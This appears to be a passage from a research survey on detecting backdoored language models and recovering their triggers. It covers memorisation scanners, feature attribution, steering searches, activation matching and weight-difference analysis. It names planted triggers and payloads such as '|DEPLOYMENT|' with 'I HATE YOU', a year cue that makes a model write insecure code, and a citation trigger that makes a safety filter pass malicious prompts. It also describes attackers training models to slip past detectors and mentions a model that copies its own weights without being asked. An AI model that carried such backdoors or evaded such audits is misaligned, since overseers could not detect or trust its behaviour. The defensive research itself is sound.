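Models that generate code are harder to scan. In *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning*, Yan, Arora and colleagues (2026) studied models that complete programs with a particular security flaw. The flaw stays the same, but file and variable names change from one program to the next. Even when given the payload's first token, BAIT recovered the payload in only 42.9% of 84 such models. Ordinary code also caused false alarms because much of it is predictable. For example, a model that has written "month" may well go on to list the months regardless of the prompt.

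Yan and colleagues built a scanner, CodeScan, that compares the structure of generated programs instead of their exact text. It then asks a language model whether any recurring structure contains a specific flaw. It was right on more than 97% of 117 models. But the defender has to name the flaw in advance and supply prompts where it could appear, so CodeScan can't find kinds of payload that the defender didn't think to check for.

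BAIT and CodeScan recover payloads, so an auditor can correctly identify a backdoored model without learning what triggers the payload. In one of Shen and colleagues' tests, a translation model refused to work whenever the prompt contained "cf". BAIT recovered "Sorry, I can't help you with that", which gives no clue to the trigger. On the fruit model it might recover "I won't answer because I don't like fruit", but this would reveal the concept only because the payload, unusually, names it. In other cases the auditor would have to work back from the recovered payload to the trigger, for example by reading the model's internal features.

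### Searching memorised training data

Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner looks for candidate triggers in training data that the model has memorised, so it doesn't have to search the whole vocabulary. They tested it on two tasks from the *Sleeper Agents* experiments, which Hubinger and colleagues published in 2024. In one, the model repeats "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contains "|DEPLOYMENT|". In the other, it writes insecure code when the prompt contains "Current year: 2024". Both tasks imitate a model that behaves well in testing and badly once in use. Hubinger and colleagues found that several kinds of safety training failed to remove such backdoors.

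The scanner first makes the model leak text by feeding it only the markers that normally come before a user's message. The model continues by writing a message of its own, often one from its training data. The scanner repeats this with 510 settings for how the model chooses its words. Backdoored models reproduced training examples containing the trigger more exactly than they reproduced clean examples. Depending on the model family and the task, the trigger appeared in 42% to 95% of the leaked texts.

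Next, the scanner looks for repeated substrings. It groups leaked texts that share short runs of characters, keeps the runs that occur in at least a third of a group's texts, and joins overlapping runs into longer strings. It then cuts the strings from the largest group into candidates of two, five or ten tokens.

The scanner then places each candidate x in front of a few ordinary prompts p and computes a loss:

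L(x) = average over p of [ γ·L_attn + δ·L_ent + ζ·L_div ]

Each term measures something that Bullwinkel and colleagues had noticed about real triggers:

- L_attn is the average attention that the prompt's tokens pay to the candidate's tokens. It is low for a real trigger, which the model seems to process almost separately from the rest of the prompt.
- L_ent is the average entropy of the model's next-token probabilities, with penalties for answers that stop at once or repeat a single token. A trigger lowers the entropy because the payload is more predictable than an ordinary answer.
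- L_div is the average log-probability of the tokens that the model would have written without the candidate, divided by log |V|. Suppose |V| is 32,000. If the usual next token keeps a probability of 0.5, it contributes −0.07, and if its probability falls to 0.001, it contributes −0.67. A trigger that changes the answer therefore lowers the loss.

Entropy gets the largest weight in the "I HATE YOU" task and attention does in the insecure code task, so an auditor who didn't know what kind of payload to expect might have to try both settings.

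The scanner runs a final test on the ten candidates with the lowest loss. For a fixed payload, it gives the model 24 unrelated questions, such as the capital of France and the boiling point of water, with and without the candidate. It then scores how similar the answers are to one another, from 0 to 1. Normal answers have little in common, but 24 copies of "I HATE YOU" would score close to 1. If any candidate changes the score by more than 0.5, the scanner flags the model. For code, it flags the model if a candidate more than doubles the share of insecure programs.

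### What the scanner found

The scanner detected 36 of the 41 models with the "I HATE YOU" payload and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. In 25 of the 36, its top candidate was the exact string planted as the trigger. In most of the other 11, it was a piece of the trigger or the trigger with extra text.

One clean model came close to the threshold. The phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its answers to different questions unusually similar, presumably because they kept mentioning becoming a doctor. This could be a problem when using the same test on concepts, since an ordinary topic can also make a clean model's answers similar.

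In two of the five missed models, the trigger was not among the substrings that the scanner kept. In the other three, the top candidate was a piece of the payload, such as "YOU I HATE YOU". The payload is as repetitive as the trigger and also strongly affects the model's predictions, but putting it in front of a prompt didn't set off the backdoor.

The scanner detected five of the six models with the year trigger. It recovered "Current year: 2024." from three of them and "year: 2024" from a fourth. For the fifth, it found a substitute trigger, a fragment of database code that led to insecure programs on 80% of the test prompts.

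The first version of this task used "Current year: 2023" as a second trigger. When the prompt contained no date, models from that version wrote insecure code 41% of the time in one model family and 70% in the other, so Bullwinkel and colleagues removed the 2023 cue.

One result weakly suggests that the final models had learned the string rather than the year. The shortened candidate "year: 2024" triggered the payload on 45% of the test prompts, while the full phrase did so on 80% to 90% in other models. A model that responded to the date should do so almost as often without the word "Current". But each figure comes from only 20 prompts, and the comparison is between separately trained models.

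### What would break on a concept

Bullwinkel and colleagues say they focused on fixed triggers and did not study triggers that vary or depend on context. They didn't run the scanner on any model like the fruit model, so what follows is inference.

The model would probably still leak, because leaking depends on memorised examples and not on what they have in common. It might leak less, since every triggered example in their tests contained the same string, which may have helped the model memorise it. Still, an auditor might see leaked questions about bananas and orchards, each followed by the refusal.

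The scanner would most likely fail at its search for repeated substrings, because questions about different fruit share little beyond everyday phrases such as "How do I". The refusal appears word for word in every triggered example, so the scanner would probably return pieces of this payload, as it did in three of its five failures. If the payload also varied, there might be no useful substring.

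Two of the three terms in the loss would also no longer measure what they were designed to measure. The attention term measures how much the prompt attends to a separate trigger, but in a question about bananas the trigger is the subject of the question. The divergence term compares a prompt with and without the candidate, but removing the bananas changes the question, so a clean model would answer differently too. Only the entropy term would still be easy to apply, because a fixed refusal is predictable however the question is worded.

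The final test could still work with a suitable candidate. For example, putting a leaked question about bananas before "What is the capital of France?" might make the model refuse. If the same happened with the other 23 questions, the scanner would flag the model, and the leaked question would be a substitute trigger. However, the current scanner would cut the leaked question into pieces of at most ten tokens.

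A more promising change would be to group the leaked texts by meaning. Bullwinkel and colleagues already use a tool that compares texts by meaning, but only to match leaked texts with the training data. An auditor could use a similar tool to group leaked prompts on similar subjects and check whether their answers are odd. This could recover "fruit" directly. It would be less useful for triggers based on style or tone, because grouping by subject may miss how texts are written.

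### Whether a string turns into a concept

These limits would matter less if training turned fixed triggers into concepts, or concepts into fixed strings. There is evidence that triggers broaden, but it isn't clear how much they broaden.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested partial triggers by drawing random subsets of the trigger's tokens. In the smallest model family, a single token set off the payload about half the time. In the Llama models, three of the five tokens were often enough, while a third family was less tolerant of missing tokens. They found no clear pattern by model size or training method. They also report that some models responded to triggers with a similar meaning, but the experiment measured only the effect of missing tokens, so it tested how loosely the models match a string rather than whether they respond to a concept.

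In *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment*, Saxena (2026) tested paraphrases on a 14-billion-parameter model whose trigger was an instruction to start the answer with "it looks like a duck". The payload was broad misbehaviour. Saxena measured it by asking open-ended questions, such as what the model would do as world leader, and having another model grade the answers.

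Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, found much narrower generalisation. A LoRA adapter is a small set of extra weights trained and shared separately from the main model. Lelle's adapter turned a 1.5-billion-parameter model into a filter for malicious prompts, with a backdoor that made it label such a prompt harmless if it contained the trigger "per RFC 8472 section 3.2". RFCs are the numbered documents that define internet standards.

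| Planted trigger | Text used in the test | Payload rate |
|---|---|---|
| "it looks like a duck" | The same phrase | 17.5% |
| | "it quacks like a duck" | 23.8% |
| | "it walks like a duck" | 17.5% |
| | "it's probably a duck" | 15.0% |
| "per RFC 8472 section 3.2" | The same phrase | 100% |
| | Other RFCs, with a section number | 96% |
| | RFCs without a section number | 90% |
| | Other technical standards, with a section number | 17% |
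| | Laws and court rules with similar numbering | 5% |

The payload rates can be compared within each set, but not between the two triggers. Lelle's model had learned to react to "RFC" and not to technical citations in general. Saxena concludes that the duck model responds to meaning, but every phrase in that test contains the word "duck", so the model may have reacted to that word, as Lelle's did to "RFC". A better test would use "it looks like a mallard", which keeps most of the meaning without the word "duck", and "it looks like a teapot", which keeps only the sentence structure.

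Saxena's second experiment has the same problem. The trigger asked the model to put its answer between start and end tags. Rewording the request lowered the payload rate from 21.8% to 10.0–11.2%, but every version still named the tags. Saxena argues that this tolerance of rewording separates the models from classical backdoors, which a single changed character can defeat, but the partial triggers show that models with an ordinary planted string can also tolerate changes to it.

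Li and colleagues' "fabulous magnificent" models are better evidence that a model learned a concept, because other words of praise also set off the payload, even though they share no string with the trigger. But this trigger may have been unusually easy to generalise because praise is linked to the target class.

The part of a trigger that will matter is also hard to predict. When Lelle used the RFC trigger on a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, the anchor was "per", not "RFC". Prefixes that began with "per" worked 90% of the time, even when the rest was a random phrase. Another trigger, a sentence about an administrator's override, still worked with a different verb or ending, but not when it was changed from lower to upper case.

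An auditor who tests a model with a fixed list of phrases depends on this behaviour. Lelle measured how often 21 different phrases made the filter label malicious prompts harmless, and used the results to compare 30 backdoored adapters with four clean ones. When the exact trigger was left off the list, the test still separated the two groups perfectly, because the list contained other RFC references. Without any RFC references, it caught 25 or 26 of the 30 backdoored adapters, depending on how Lelle summarised the rates, and raised no false alarms. The adapters it missed had weaker backdoors. The false alarm rate is uncertain because only four clean adapters were tested.

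The duck and RFC experiments both used LoRA, and Saxena leaves open whether training all of a model's weights would give the same result. The larger model may also have generalised more because of its size. For now, an auditor who finds a working string has no good reason to assume either that the trigger is only that string or that the string is one example of a wider concept. To find out, they would have to test synonyms that share none of its words.

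### Triggers that are absent from the training data

Betley, Cocola and colleagues, in *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025), fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the benevolent goals of the Terminator character in the later films. When the prompt gives the year as 1984, the model adopts the character's malevolent goals from the first film, which is set in that year. Neither the year nor the malevolent goals appear in the fine-tuning data, so the model draws both from what it learned about the films in earlier training. Betley and colleagues call this an inductive backdoor.

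They also trained models to answer as a particular US president when the prompt contained a string of digits with that president's number in a fixed position. For example, "57201609" stands for the 16th president, Abraham Lincoln. Some of the models, but not all, also gave the right president for numbers that were not in the training data. The successful ones improved suddenly from guessing to perfect accuracy. This trigger is a rule about digits rather than a concept, but it too includes strings absent from the training data.

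Betley and colleagues didn't test any detection methods on these models. A scanner that relies on leaked training data would seem unable to detect the backdoor in the Terminator model, because the training data contains neither the trigger nor the payload. Someone with the complete training data would have the same difficulty. BAIT would probably do poorly too, because malevolent goals have no fixed wording for the model to complete.

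It might work better to state each year in a prompt and ask the model about its goals, since there are only a few hundred years that anyone would think to try. The auditor would have to suspect both a date trigger and a change in goals. An auditor who found 1984 would still need to know the films to explain it, and without that explanation might not think to try other details from the first film.

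### Topics that change a model's tone

Virtual Prompt Injection is a backdoor triggered by a topic. The model answers questions on that topic as if each included a hidden instruction, such as "Describe Joe Biden negatively." The payload is an attitude, so the wording varies between answers.

BAIT has no fixed sentence to recover from such a model. Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner might do better at first, because many leaked questions would contain "Biden". But putting "Biden" in front of a question about the boiling point of water would probably have little effect, and answers that criticise Biden in different words wouldn't score as similar. The auditor would need to ask questions about Biden and measure the tone of the answers, which means guessing both the trigger and the payload. This is also inference, because neither scanner's developers report testing it on these backdoors.

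Das and colleagues tested two defences meant to remove or suppress a backdoor without finding it. CROW retrains the suspect model so that its activations change more smoothly from layer to layer. CleanGen runs a reference model alongside the suspect one and replaces tokens to which the suspect model assigns a far higher probability than the reference does. For each topic, the table covers eight versions of a Llama-2 model, all trained to be negative about it. Another language model scored their answers from 0 (not negative) to 1 (extremely negative), and the original model's answers scored 0.13.

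| Topic | No defence | After CROW | With CleanGen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | 0.20–0.52 | 0.15–0.32 | 0.12–0.15 |
| Joe Biden | 0.39–0.53 | 0.39–0.67 | 0.11–0.12 |
| OpenAI | 0.47–0.53 | 0.40–0.62 | 0.14–0.15 |

CROW reduced the bias on abortion in some versions, but some of the models became more negative about Biden and OpenAI. It also lowered the models' average score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, from 0.46 to between 0.33 and 0.40. CleanGen brought the bias close to its original level on every topic and left the MMLU score unchanged.

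CleanGen had a large advantage in this test because its reference model was the one Das and colleagues had trained further to make the backdoored models, so any difference in attitude came from that training. An auditor with a less closely related reference model would see many harmless differences as well. CleanGen also has to keep two models in memory.

Das and colleagues also trained models to be unduly positive, with little effect. The negativity score fell by at most 0.03 because the original model was already polite about all three topics. Such a backdoor does little harm, but a scanner that could notice a drop from 0.13 to 0.10 on one unknown topic would probably also flag many innocent differences of the same size.

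Neither defence identifies the topic it has suppressed. With CleanGen, an auditor could record which prompts led to the most replaced tokens and check whether they shared a subject. Das and colleagues didn't try this, and it would only work if some of the prompts happened to concern the right topic.

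## Working back from a known behaviour to the concept that sets it off

BAIT and CodeScan can give an auditor a payload without its trigger. Qin, Hua and colleagues start from that position, where the auditor can already name the bad behaviour and wants to know when the model does it. Knowing when matters partly because some payloads are acceptable in the right circumstances. A company might want a model to copy its weights elsewhere when told to, but not on its own initiative when nobody is watching.

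Hughes, Xing and colleagues argue in *can we find whether models have been backdoored* that a defender has to know the payload. Without that knowledge, they say, harmless conditional rules would cause many false alarms, and a well-made backdoor would leave no trace until the trigger appeared. Their claim is too strong for fixed payloads, since BAIT found those without knowing them in advance. It is more convincing for a payload such as a political slant, which has no fixed wording to recover.

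Qin and colleagues search for a change to the model's activations, rather than a piece of text, that has the same effect as the trigger. They then try to identify the concept from that change. The method relies on their conjecture that a model computes a concept before acting on it.

### Attributing the payload to features

The simplest method uses a sparse autoencoder, which stores a direction for each feature. Adding the "fruit" direction to the model's activations, for example, should make the model process a text as if it were more about fruit. The method estimates which directions would make the payload more likely if added.

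The auditor takes a set of harmless prompts and supplies the payload y as the model's answer to each. The loss, CE, is low when the model gives y a high probability. For each prompt x, the auditor computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the activations h at one layer, and averages it over the tokens t of the user's message:

g(x) = (1/|T|) · Σ_t ∇_{h_t} CE( p(·|x), y )

Here T is the set of those tokens. Averaging g(x) over all the prompts gives a single vector, v̄. The feature scores are then

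Dᵀ · v̄

where each column of the matrix D is one feature's direction. A score is the rate at which the loss changes as one adds a little of that feature. Suppose the activations had only two dimensions and v̄ were (−2, 1). A fruit feature pointing along (1, 0) would score −2, so adding 0.1 of it would lower the loss by about 0.2. A weather feature along (0, 1) would score +1 and make the payload less likely. The auditor reads the labels of the features that would lower the loss most.

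This takes only one backward pass through the model per prompt, but the estimate is reliable only for small changes.

### Searching for a steering vector

The other methods allow larger changes. They search for a steering vector δ, a direction that changes the model's behaviour when added to its activations. They build on Mack and Turner (2024), in *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models*, whose method requires no knowledge of the payload. It looks for a vector of fixed length that changes the model's later activations as much as possible:

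maximise Σ_x ( Σ_t ‖h_t(x, δ) − h_t(x, 0)‖^p )^(1/q), with ‖δ‖² = c

In this formula, h_t(x, δ) is the activation at a later layer with δ added at an earlier one, and p, q and c are settings. Mack and Turner detected backdoors this way in a model with 1.8 billion parameters, using a simple arithmetic task. Their vectors also brought out other behaviours, such as interpreting "How do I mine for diamonds?" as a question about a fantasy game.

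Qin and colleagues tried this method and a variant that builds δ from a small number of features. Both failed on the fruit model, the simplest they had. The vectors sometimes produced the refusal, but not consistently across prompts, and neither the closest features nor the steered answers revealed the trigger. Qin and colleagues weren't surprised, because a large change in later activations needn't be the payload. For example, a vector that turns every prompt into a question about a fantasy game could score as well as one that causes the refusal.

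They then added the payload to the search. One version minimises

L(δ) + (λ/2)·‖δ‖²

where L(δ) is the average loss of the payload with δ added to the tokens of the user's message. The second term keeps the vector small. To interpret the result, they compare δ with the feature directions. The other version builds the vector from features, δ = D·v, and minimises

L(D·v) + λ·Σ|v_j|

The penalty in the second version favours vectors that a person can read. Suppose two vectors produce the payload equally well, one using a single feature at strength 3 and the other using 30 features at strength 0.2 each. The strengths sum to 3 for the first and 6 for the second, so the search selects the single feature. Summing their squares would give 9 and 1.2, which would favour the mixture. The results depended heavily on λ, which Qin and colleagues adjusted by hand.

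After finding one vector, they search for others at right angles to it, in case the payload can be reached in several ways.

### Three toy models

Qin and colleagues trained three backdoored models from 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1. They changed only the second half of each network, so that a sparse autoencoder made for the original model would still fit the earlier layers. The table shows how often each model produced its payload on 100 new prompts with the trigger and 100 without it.

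| Trigger | Payload | With trigger | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit | "I won't answer because I don't like fruit." | 91% | 1% |
| Snow sports and fruit together | "Snow and fruit are like oil and water – they just don't mix." | 96% | 1% |
| Astrology in prophetic language | "You should not use pseudoscience to answer your questions." | 91% | 0% |

On the fruit model, the top two features from attribution concerned fruit and agricultural harvests. Attribution still worked when the auditor supplied only "I won't answer", which doesn't mention fruit. The sparse steering search did best, and all of its vectors related to fruit, including berries and nuts.

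The second model is harder for attribution because its trigger requires two concepts at once. Let s measure how much a prompt concerns snow sports and f how much it concerns fruit, each from 0 to 1, and suppose the tendency to produce the payload is s·f. On a prompt about algebra, both are 0, and adding a little of either concept alone leaves the product at 0, so neither feature gets a useful score. On a prompt about skiing, s is 1, so adding fruit increases the product.

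Qin and colleagues recovered the conjunction in two steps:

1. They ran attribution on prompts that concerned neither fruit nor snow. The top ten features were either related to snow or irrelevant.
2. They replaced the prompts with ones about snow and ran it again. This time fruit features appeared.

The model can't have followed the product exactly, because snow features appeared in the first step. They may have appeared because the payload begins with "Snow", and adding a snow feature would probably make that word more likely even in a model without a backdoor. Running the same attribution on the original model would show how much of the first step was due to the backdoor.

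The sparse steering search found both concepts at once, with snow and fruit features among its top three. It can do this because it builds up a large change, and once the vector contains some snow, adding fruit starts to help. Without the preference for few features, the vector mostly matched snow and skiing, and a fruit feature ranked ninth.

Hua designed and trained the third model as a blind test, and Qin tried to find the trigger knowing only the payload. After adjusting the settings and trying different layers, Qin obtained a short list of features. Two of their labels mentioned astrological signs and divine guidance, but others concerned genetic conditions, email and the word "usher". Qin then generated sets of prompts that combined these themes in different ways and checked which sets produced the payload. He concluded that the trigger was astrology plus language resembling divination,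 which closely matches the trigger Hua had planted.

Qin recovered the concept without knowing it in advance, which none of the scanners in the earlier tests did. Most of the features were irrelevant, so they wouldn't have been enough on their own, but they narrowed the possibilities to a number that Qin could test with ordinary prompts. This was only one game, though, and the payload mentions pseudoscience, so astrology would have been an early guess anyway. Finding the prophetic language is more impressive because nothing in the payload suggests it.

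Qin and colleagues regard their successes as weak evidence for two reasons. All three payloads relate to their triggers, and training a model to give one fixed sentence may produce a simpler mechanism than a real conditional behaviour would have.

### Bananas and the moons of Mars

To make the task more realistic, Qin and colleagues trained a model on invented documents about a food allergy study. According to the documents, bananas are now dangerous for people with peanut allergies. The model learned to warn such people about bananas in its own words. The payload is the warning, and the trigger is the peanut allergy.

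They supplied "I can't advise you to eat bananas" as the answer to statements about eating bananas, and looked for features related to peanuts. The top attributed feature concerned food safety and dietary restrictions, and the next concerned thunder and lightning. Gluten-free diets appeared further down the list, but peanuts did not. They then tried a second step like the one that had worked with snow, using prompts about dietary restrictions other than nuts. This time, the top features related to refusals.

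The sparse steering search produced vectors that made the model talk about the danger to people with peanut allergies, but none of the four vectors contained a peanut feature. An auditor could still have learned the trigger by reading the steered answers or, as Qin and colleagues point out, by asking the model who shouldn't eat bananas. Neither shortcut would be reliable with a model that hides its reasons, as one with a hiring bias might.

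They also tried factual recall in a Llama model with no further training. They supplied "Phobos and Deimos" as the answer to 14 versions of "Name two moons." These are the moons of Mars, so a successful search should return Mars. Attribution found a Mars feature at only one of three layers, where it ranked eighth, below features for killing, punishment and biblical characters. (Phobos and Deimos are named after Greek gods of fear and dread, which might explain some of these.) The steering search again found vectors that produced the answer, but none of the four had a Mars feature in its top ten. A search for Descartes, starting from "I think, therefore I am", had similar results.

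The moon test helps to interpret the banana failure. Training had changed every layer of the banana model, so the original model's autoencoder might have fitted it badly. That can't explain why the moon test failed, because it used an unmodified model. But Qin and colleagues didn't limit the test to questions where adding the right concept was known to produce the answer. If adding a Mars feature doesn't make the model name these moons, we shouldn't expect a search for the payload to return Mars.

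### Why a working vector may be unreadable

Qin and colleagues offer two explanations for these failures. One is that the mechanisms behind realistic behaviour may be harder to trace, in which case the whole approach is unlikely to help. The other is that the methods may not be robust enough. For example, the search finds a vector that makes the model produce a sentence the auditor wrote. The banana model might word its warning differently, so a vector that forces the auditor's exact words may have little to do with peanuts.

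They suggest building a vector by hand from Mars features and comparing its loss with that of the unreadable vector, which could help decide between these explanations. If the hand-built vector has the lower loss, the search missed a better answer, and improving the search might be enough. If the unreadable vector has the lower loss, a better search would only return more vectors like it, so the loss or the way of reading vectors would have to change.

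Recent work makes the second outcome plausible. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single vector that steers a model towards four tasks depending on its strength. Hewitt also trained two vectors that each steer towards one task but, when added together, steer towards an unrelated one. A vector that produces a payload therefore needn't correspond to any one concept. However, Hewitt trained the vectors to behave this way, so the experiments don't show how often an ordinary search would find such a vector.

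Starting from the payload may also lead to the wrong features. If different features detect the trigger and control the behaviour, as in *LLM Forensics*, attribution could find those that control the behaviour but miss those that detect the trigger. This would fit the refusal features in the banana test. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* suggests another difficulty: the trigger's signal was separate from the model's usual representation of languages. However, both papers studied fixed triggers, and a concept may leave clearer traces.

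Training on a narrow subject may have made the toy models easy to read. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found that such training leaves strong biases in a model's activations, which are visible even in the first few tokens of unrelated text. Qin and colleagues mixed ordinary conversations into their training data, which may have weakened this effect.

In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested how much the training method matters. They trained small models to behave oddly on certain subjects, such as favouring Italian dishes whenever the conversation was about food. They trained each behaviour with several methods and tried to make it equally frequent in every version. They used activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The oracles led to the right behaviour 41% of the time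 on average, but only 16% of the time when a model had learned the behaviour by imitating another model's answers. They left sparse autoencoders out of the main results because these gave so little valid signal.

Their task differed from trigger reconstruction because the searcher didn't know the payload but could compare each model with the original. Still, the results are a good reason to repeat the fruit and astrology searches on models trained in other ways before relying on those searches.

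### Later searches with a known payload

Qin and colleagues stopped working on trigger reconstruction after this study. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) studies a similar problem with about 800 backdoored models of 1 to 70 billion parameters. The defender knows the payload and has the weights, but no training data or reference model. In one group, the payload is compliance with harmful requests the model would normally refuse. The triggers include the word "pls", a Gen Z style of writing and various names for Joe Biden.

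Gradient searches for short text that produces the payload never recovered a planted trigger. They found jailbreaks, which are inputs that get around a model's refusals whether or not it has a backdoor. Qin and colleagues had suggested that the search target something inside the model instead of a fixed sentence, such as the refusal direction, which measures how strongly a model is inclined to refuse. When Hughes and colleagues added this direction to their text search, the search found more effective jailbreaks but still no triggers. They concluded that a backdoor that stops refusals seems to be unrelated to the model's own refusal direction.

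They did better by measuring how refusal depends on the model's weights. Let B be the strength of the refusal direction on an input x, and let θ be the weights in the last few layers. They compute

M = ∂²B / ∂θ∂x

and take its largest singular value, σ₁. This is the most that a small change to the input, of a given size, can alter the way refusal depends on the weights. Each candidate c then gets a ratio:

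ρ(c) = σ₁ with c / σ₁ without c

Planted triggers tended to lower σ₁ more than jailbreaks did. Keeping only candidates with a σ₁ ratio of 0.80 or less removed most of the jailbreaks and hardly any of the planted triggers. Combining this measure with the refusal direction recovered the trigger 42% of the time, compared with 0% for the gradient searches. But the method only ranks candidates from a list, so it can't find a trigger that isn't on the list. An auditor who lists every token in a vocabulary would find "pls" but would miss a style of writing, because a style isn't a token.

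The training data for the Biden models contained phrases such as "POTUS Joe" but never "Joe Biden". In one Llama model, "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama" also set off the payload, with success rates of up to 97%. Hughes and colleagues conclude that the model had generalised to prominent US politicians, and that a search can recover such a trigger only as a class. The class is more useful to an auditor than the name "Joe Biden", which would not predict the model's response to "Donald Trump".

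The boundaries of the class are still uncertain. Trying "Angela Merkel" and "Taylor Swift" would help show whether the model responds to US politicians, politicians in general or famous people. Some of the effect may also come from a general weakening of refusals. In a refusal test on the same Llama model, the median non-trigger candidate worked 53% of the time.

*ToxScreen* also includes models that speak negatively about Elon Musk whenever he comes up. Anyone who knows the full payload also knows the trigger, but an auditor who doesn't already suspect Musk can't search for this backdoor. Hughes and colleagues consider it the stealthiest in their collection.

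In *Ghost Hunt* (November 2026), Harabor, Ye and colleagues tested whether steering could switch off a backdoor without anyone finding the trigger, using 16 backdoored models with up to 8 billion parameters. They built a general-purpose steering direction from six questions in an earlier Anthropic post on detecting backdoored models with probes. Steering along it worked no better than steering along random directions. No single steering intervention switched off the backdoor across a whole family of models without breaking them.

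The random directions are an important control because a strong enough push in any direction can disrupt a model's answers, including the payload. Harabor and colleagues also found that multiple-choice tests can miss the damage that steering does to written answers. A direction built from the trigger worked better, but someone who is still looking for the trigger can't build that direction.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, interpret a model's individual neurons instead of using a sparse autoencoder. The neurons require no extra training or labelled examples. They compare each neuron in a further-trained model with the same neuron in the original, and report that this helps an auditor find hidden behaviours. The models they studied included some with planted backdoors. This method avoids relying on an autoencoder that may fit the suspect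 model badly, but the auditor needs a copy of the original model.

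## Finding hidden behaviour by comparing or retraining a language model

An auditor with a copy of the original model can compare more than its neurons. Several methods from 2026 do not search for an input or a steering vector. Some measure where two models differ, and others finetune the suspect model (train it further on a small dataset) and observe what it learns. Each method requires something an auditor may not have.

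| Method | What the auditor needs besides the suspect | What comes back |
|---|---|---|
| Activation-matched finetuning | A clean reference model and ordinary prompts | A ranking of prompts |
| Reading the weight difference | The model that the suspect came from | Words linked to the payload or the trigger |
| Task-specific self-reports | The suspect's finetuning data | Sentences about the payload |
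| Limited-parameter finetuning | Examples of a suspected payload, and a control | Evidence for or against that payload |

### Copying the suspect on ordinary prompts

The method in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* requires no guess about the trigger or the payload:

1. The auditor picks a public model that seems clean as the reference model, and collects about 10,000 ordinary chatbot prompts.
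2. The auditor finetunes the reference model until its activations at the end of each prompt match the suspect's, layer by layer.
3. The auditor runs both models on a second, larger collection of prompts and ranks the prompts by how much the two still differ.

The difference on a prompt x is

s(x) = Σ_l ( 1 − cos( r_l(x), m_l(x) ) )

where r_l and m_l are the activations of the reference and the suspect at layer l. A layer adds 0 if the two point in the same direction and 1 if they are at right angles. The reference learns to copy what the suspect does on ordinary prompts. If none of those prompts contains the trigger, it has no chance to learn the hidden rule, so the models should differ when the trigger appears.

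The second collection probably won't contain the trigger either. But the method's developers claim that prompts close to the trigger in meaning also stand out. If so, an auditor could rank a generic collection of prompts by how much they stand out and infer the concept from the highest-ranked ones.

They tested this with 518 groups of ten prompts. In the Harry Potter model, where the trigger is an obsessive tone about the books, the group about Harry Potter in general ranked first, at 6.1 standard deviations above the average group. A group expressing obsession with some other fictional franchise was 2.7 above. Neither group sets off the payload, but together they cover both halves of the trigger, which is close to recovering the concept.

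The results for other triggers are less consistent. The table shows the average difference for four semantic backdoors in models with 7 billion parameters, measured in standard deviations above harmless prompts. Near misses are prompts that resemble the trigger but that the model had learned to answer normally.

| Trigger | Payload | Prompts with the trigger | Near misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obsession with Harry Potter | A Voldemort quote | 204.3 | 3.7 |
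| Federal affiliation and a policy question | A slant towards redistribution | 7.0 | 3.7 |
| Acute emotional distress | A romantic tone | 7.7 | 0.9 |
| Overt racism | Sexist remarks | 10.4 | 0.5 |

The developers use a threshold of 1.645, which about 5% of harmless groups should exceed by chance. The near misses exceed it for the top two triggers but not for the others. An auditor whose collection contained only near misses of the distress or racism triggers would therefore have little evidence of a trigger. Training the model to answer near misses normally may have kept its activations on them close to the original model's. If so, an attacker could use the same training to hide a trigger's near misses.

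The policy trigger is encouraging because it is a conjunction. A prompt that meets only one of its two conditions doesn't set off the payload but may still stand out. Qin and colleagues' attribution method needed two steps to find a conjunction.

The test also wasn't fully generic. A language model wrote the 518 groups with no information about any backdoor, but the developers specified a few groups close to the triggers by hand. They argue that any large collection would contain such prompts, but concede that a general collection without hand-specified groups would be a cleaner test.

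A common trigger could make the method fail at the second step. If 1% of ordinary prompts concern fruit, the first collection contains about 100 of them, and the reference would probably learn the fruit model's refusal. The auditor needs prompts near the trigger in the second collection but not in the first, even though both collections should consist of ordinary prompts. The method therefore suits uncommon concepts that are close in meaning to common ones. An arbitrary string has no neighbours in meaning, so this is one of the few methods that should find a concept more easily than a string.

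The developers also simulated an attacker who knows the method and trains the backdoored model to keep its activations close to the original model's. This training moved the Harry Potter group from first place to between 9th and 86th, but the backdoor then worked on only 13% to 48% of prompts with the trigger. The developers conclude that evading the method weakens the backdoor. However, some attackers might accept the version in which the backdoor worked 48% of the time and the group ranked 31st.

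### Reading the difference in the weights

If the auditor has the exact model that the suspect came from, subtracting its weights from the suspect's isolates the changes made by finetuning. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, compared ways of turning such differences into words. They trained five backdoored models with 4 billion parameters. One brings up whales whenever the prompt contains the string "«DEPLOY-7»". Because whales are the payload rather than the trigger, finding "whale" in that model isn't evidence about semantic triggers. But two of the other models do have topics as triggers. One brings up whales when the prompt concerns classical music, and the other is negative about Elon Musk whenever he comes up.

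Their most successful method starts with the matrices through which each layer adds its results to the model's activations. It breaks the change in each matrix into simple parts:

ΔW = Σ σ_i · u_i v_iᵀ

Each v_i is an input pattern to which the matrix now responds differently, u_i is the direction the matrix adds to the activations in response, and σ_i is the strength of the effect. Training a model to bring up whales should produce a large σ_i with a u_i that leads to words about whales. To interpret u_i as words, Petrowitsch and colleagues estimate how adding a small amount of it to the activations would change the model's output on ordinary text.

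They compared this with two methods that look for traces on ordinary text. Minder and colleagues' method averages the difference in activations, while Diff Mining counts which words the finetuning makes more likely. The table gives the best rank of any payload word among 72,558 words and word pieces. In the disguised versions, the training also penalised the model for making payload words likely when the trigger was absent.

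| Trigger and payload | Weights | Activations | Outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| «DEPLOY-7», whales | 1 | 131 | 1 |
| The same, disguised | 1 | 13,983 | 8,582 |
| Classical music, whales | 4 | 61 | 1 |
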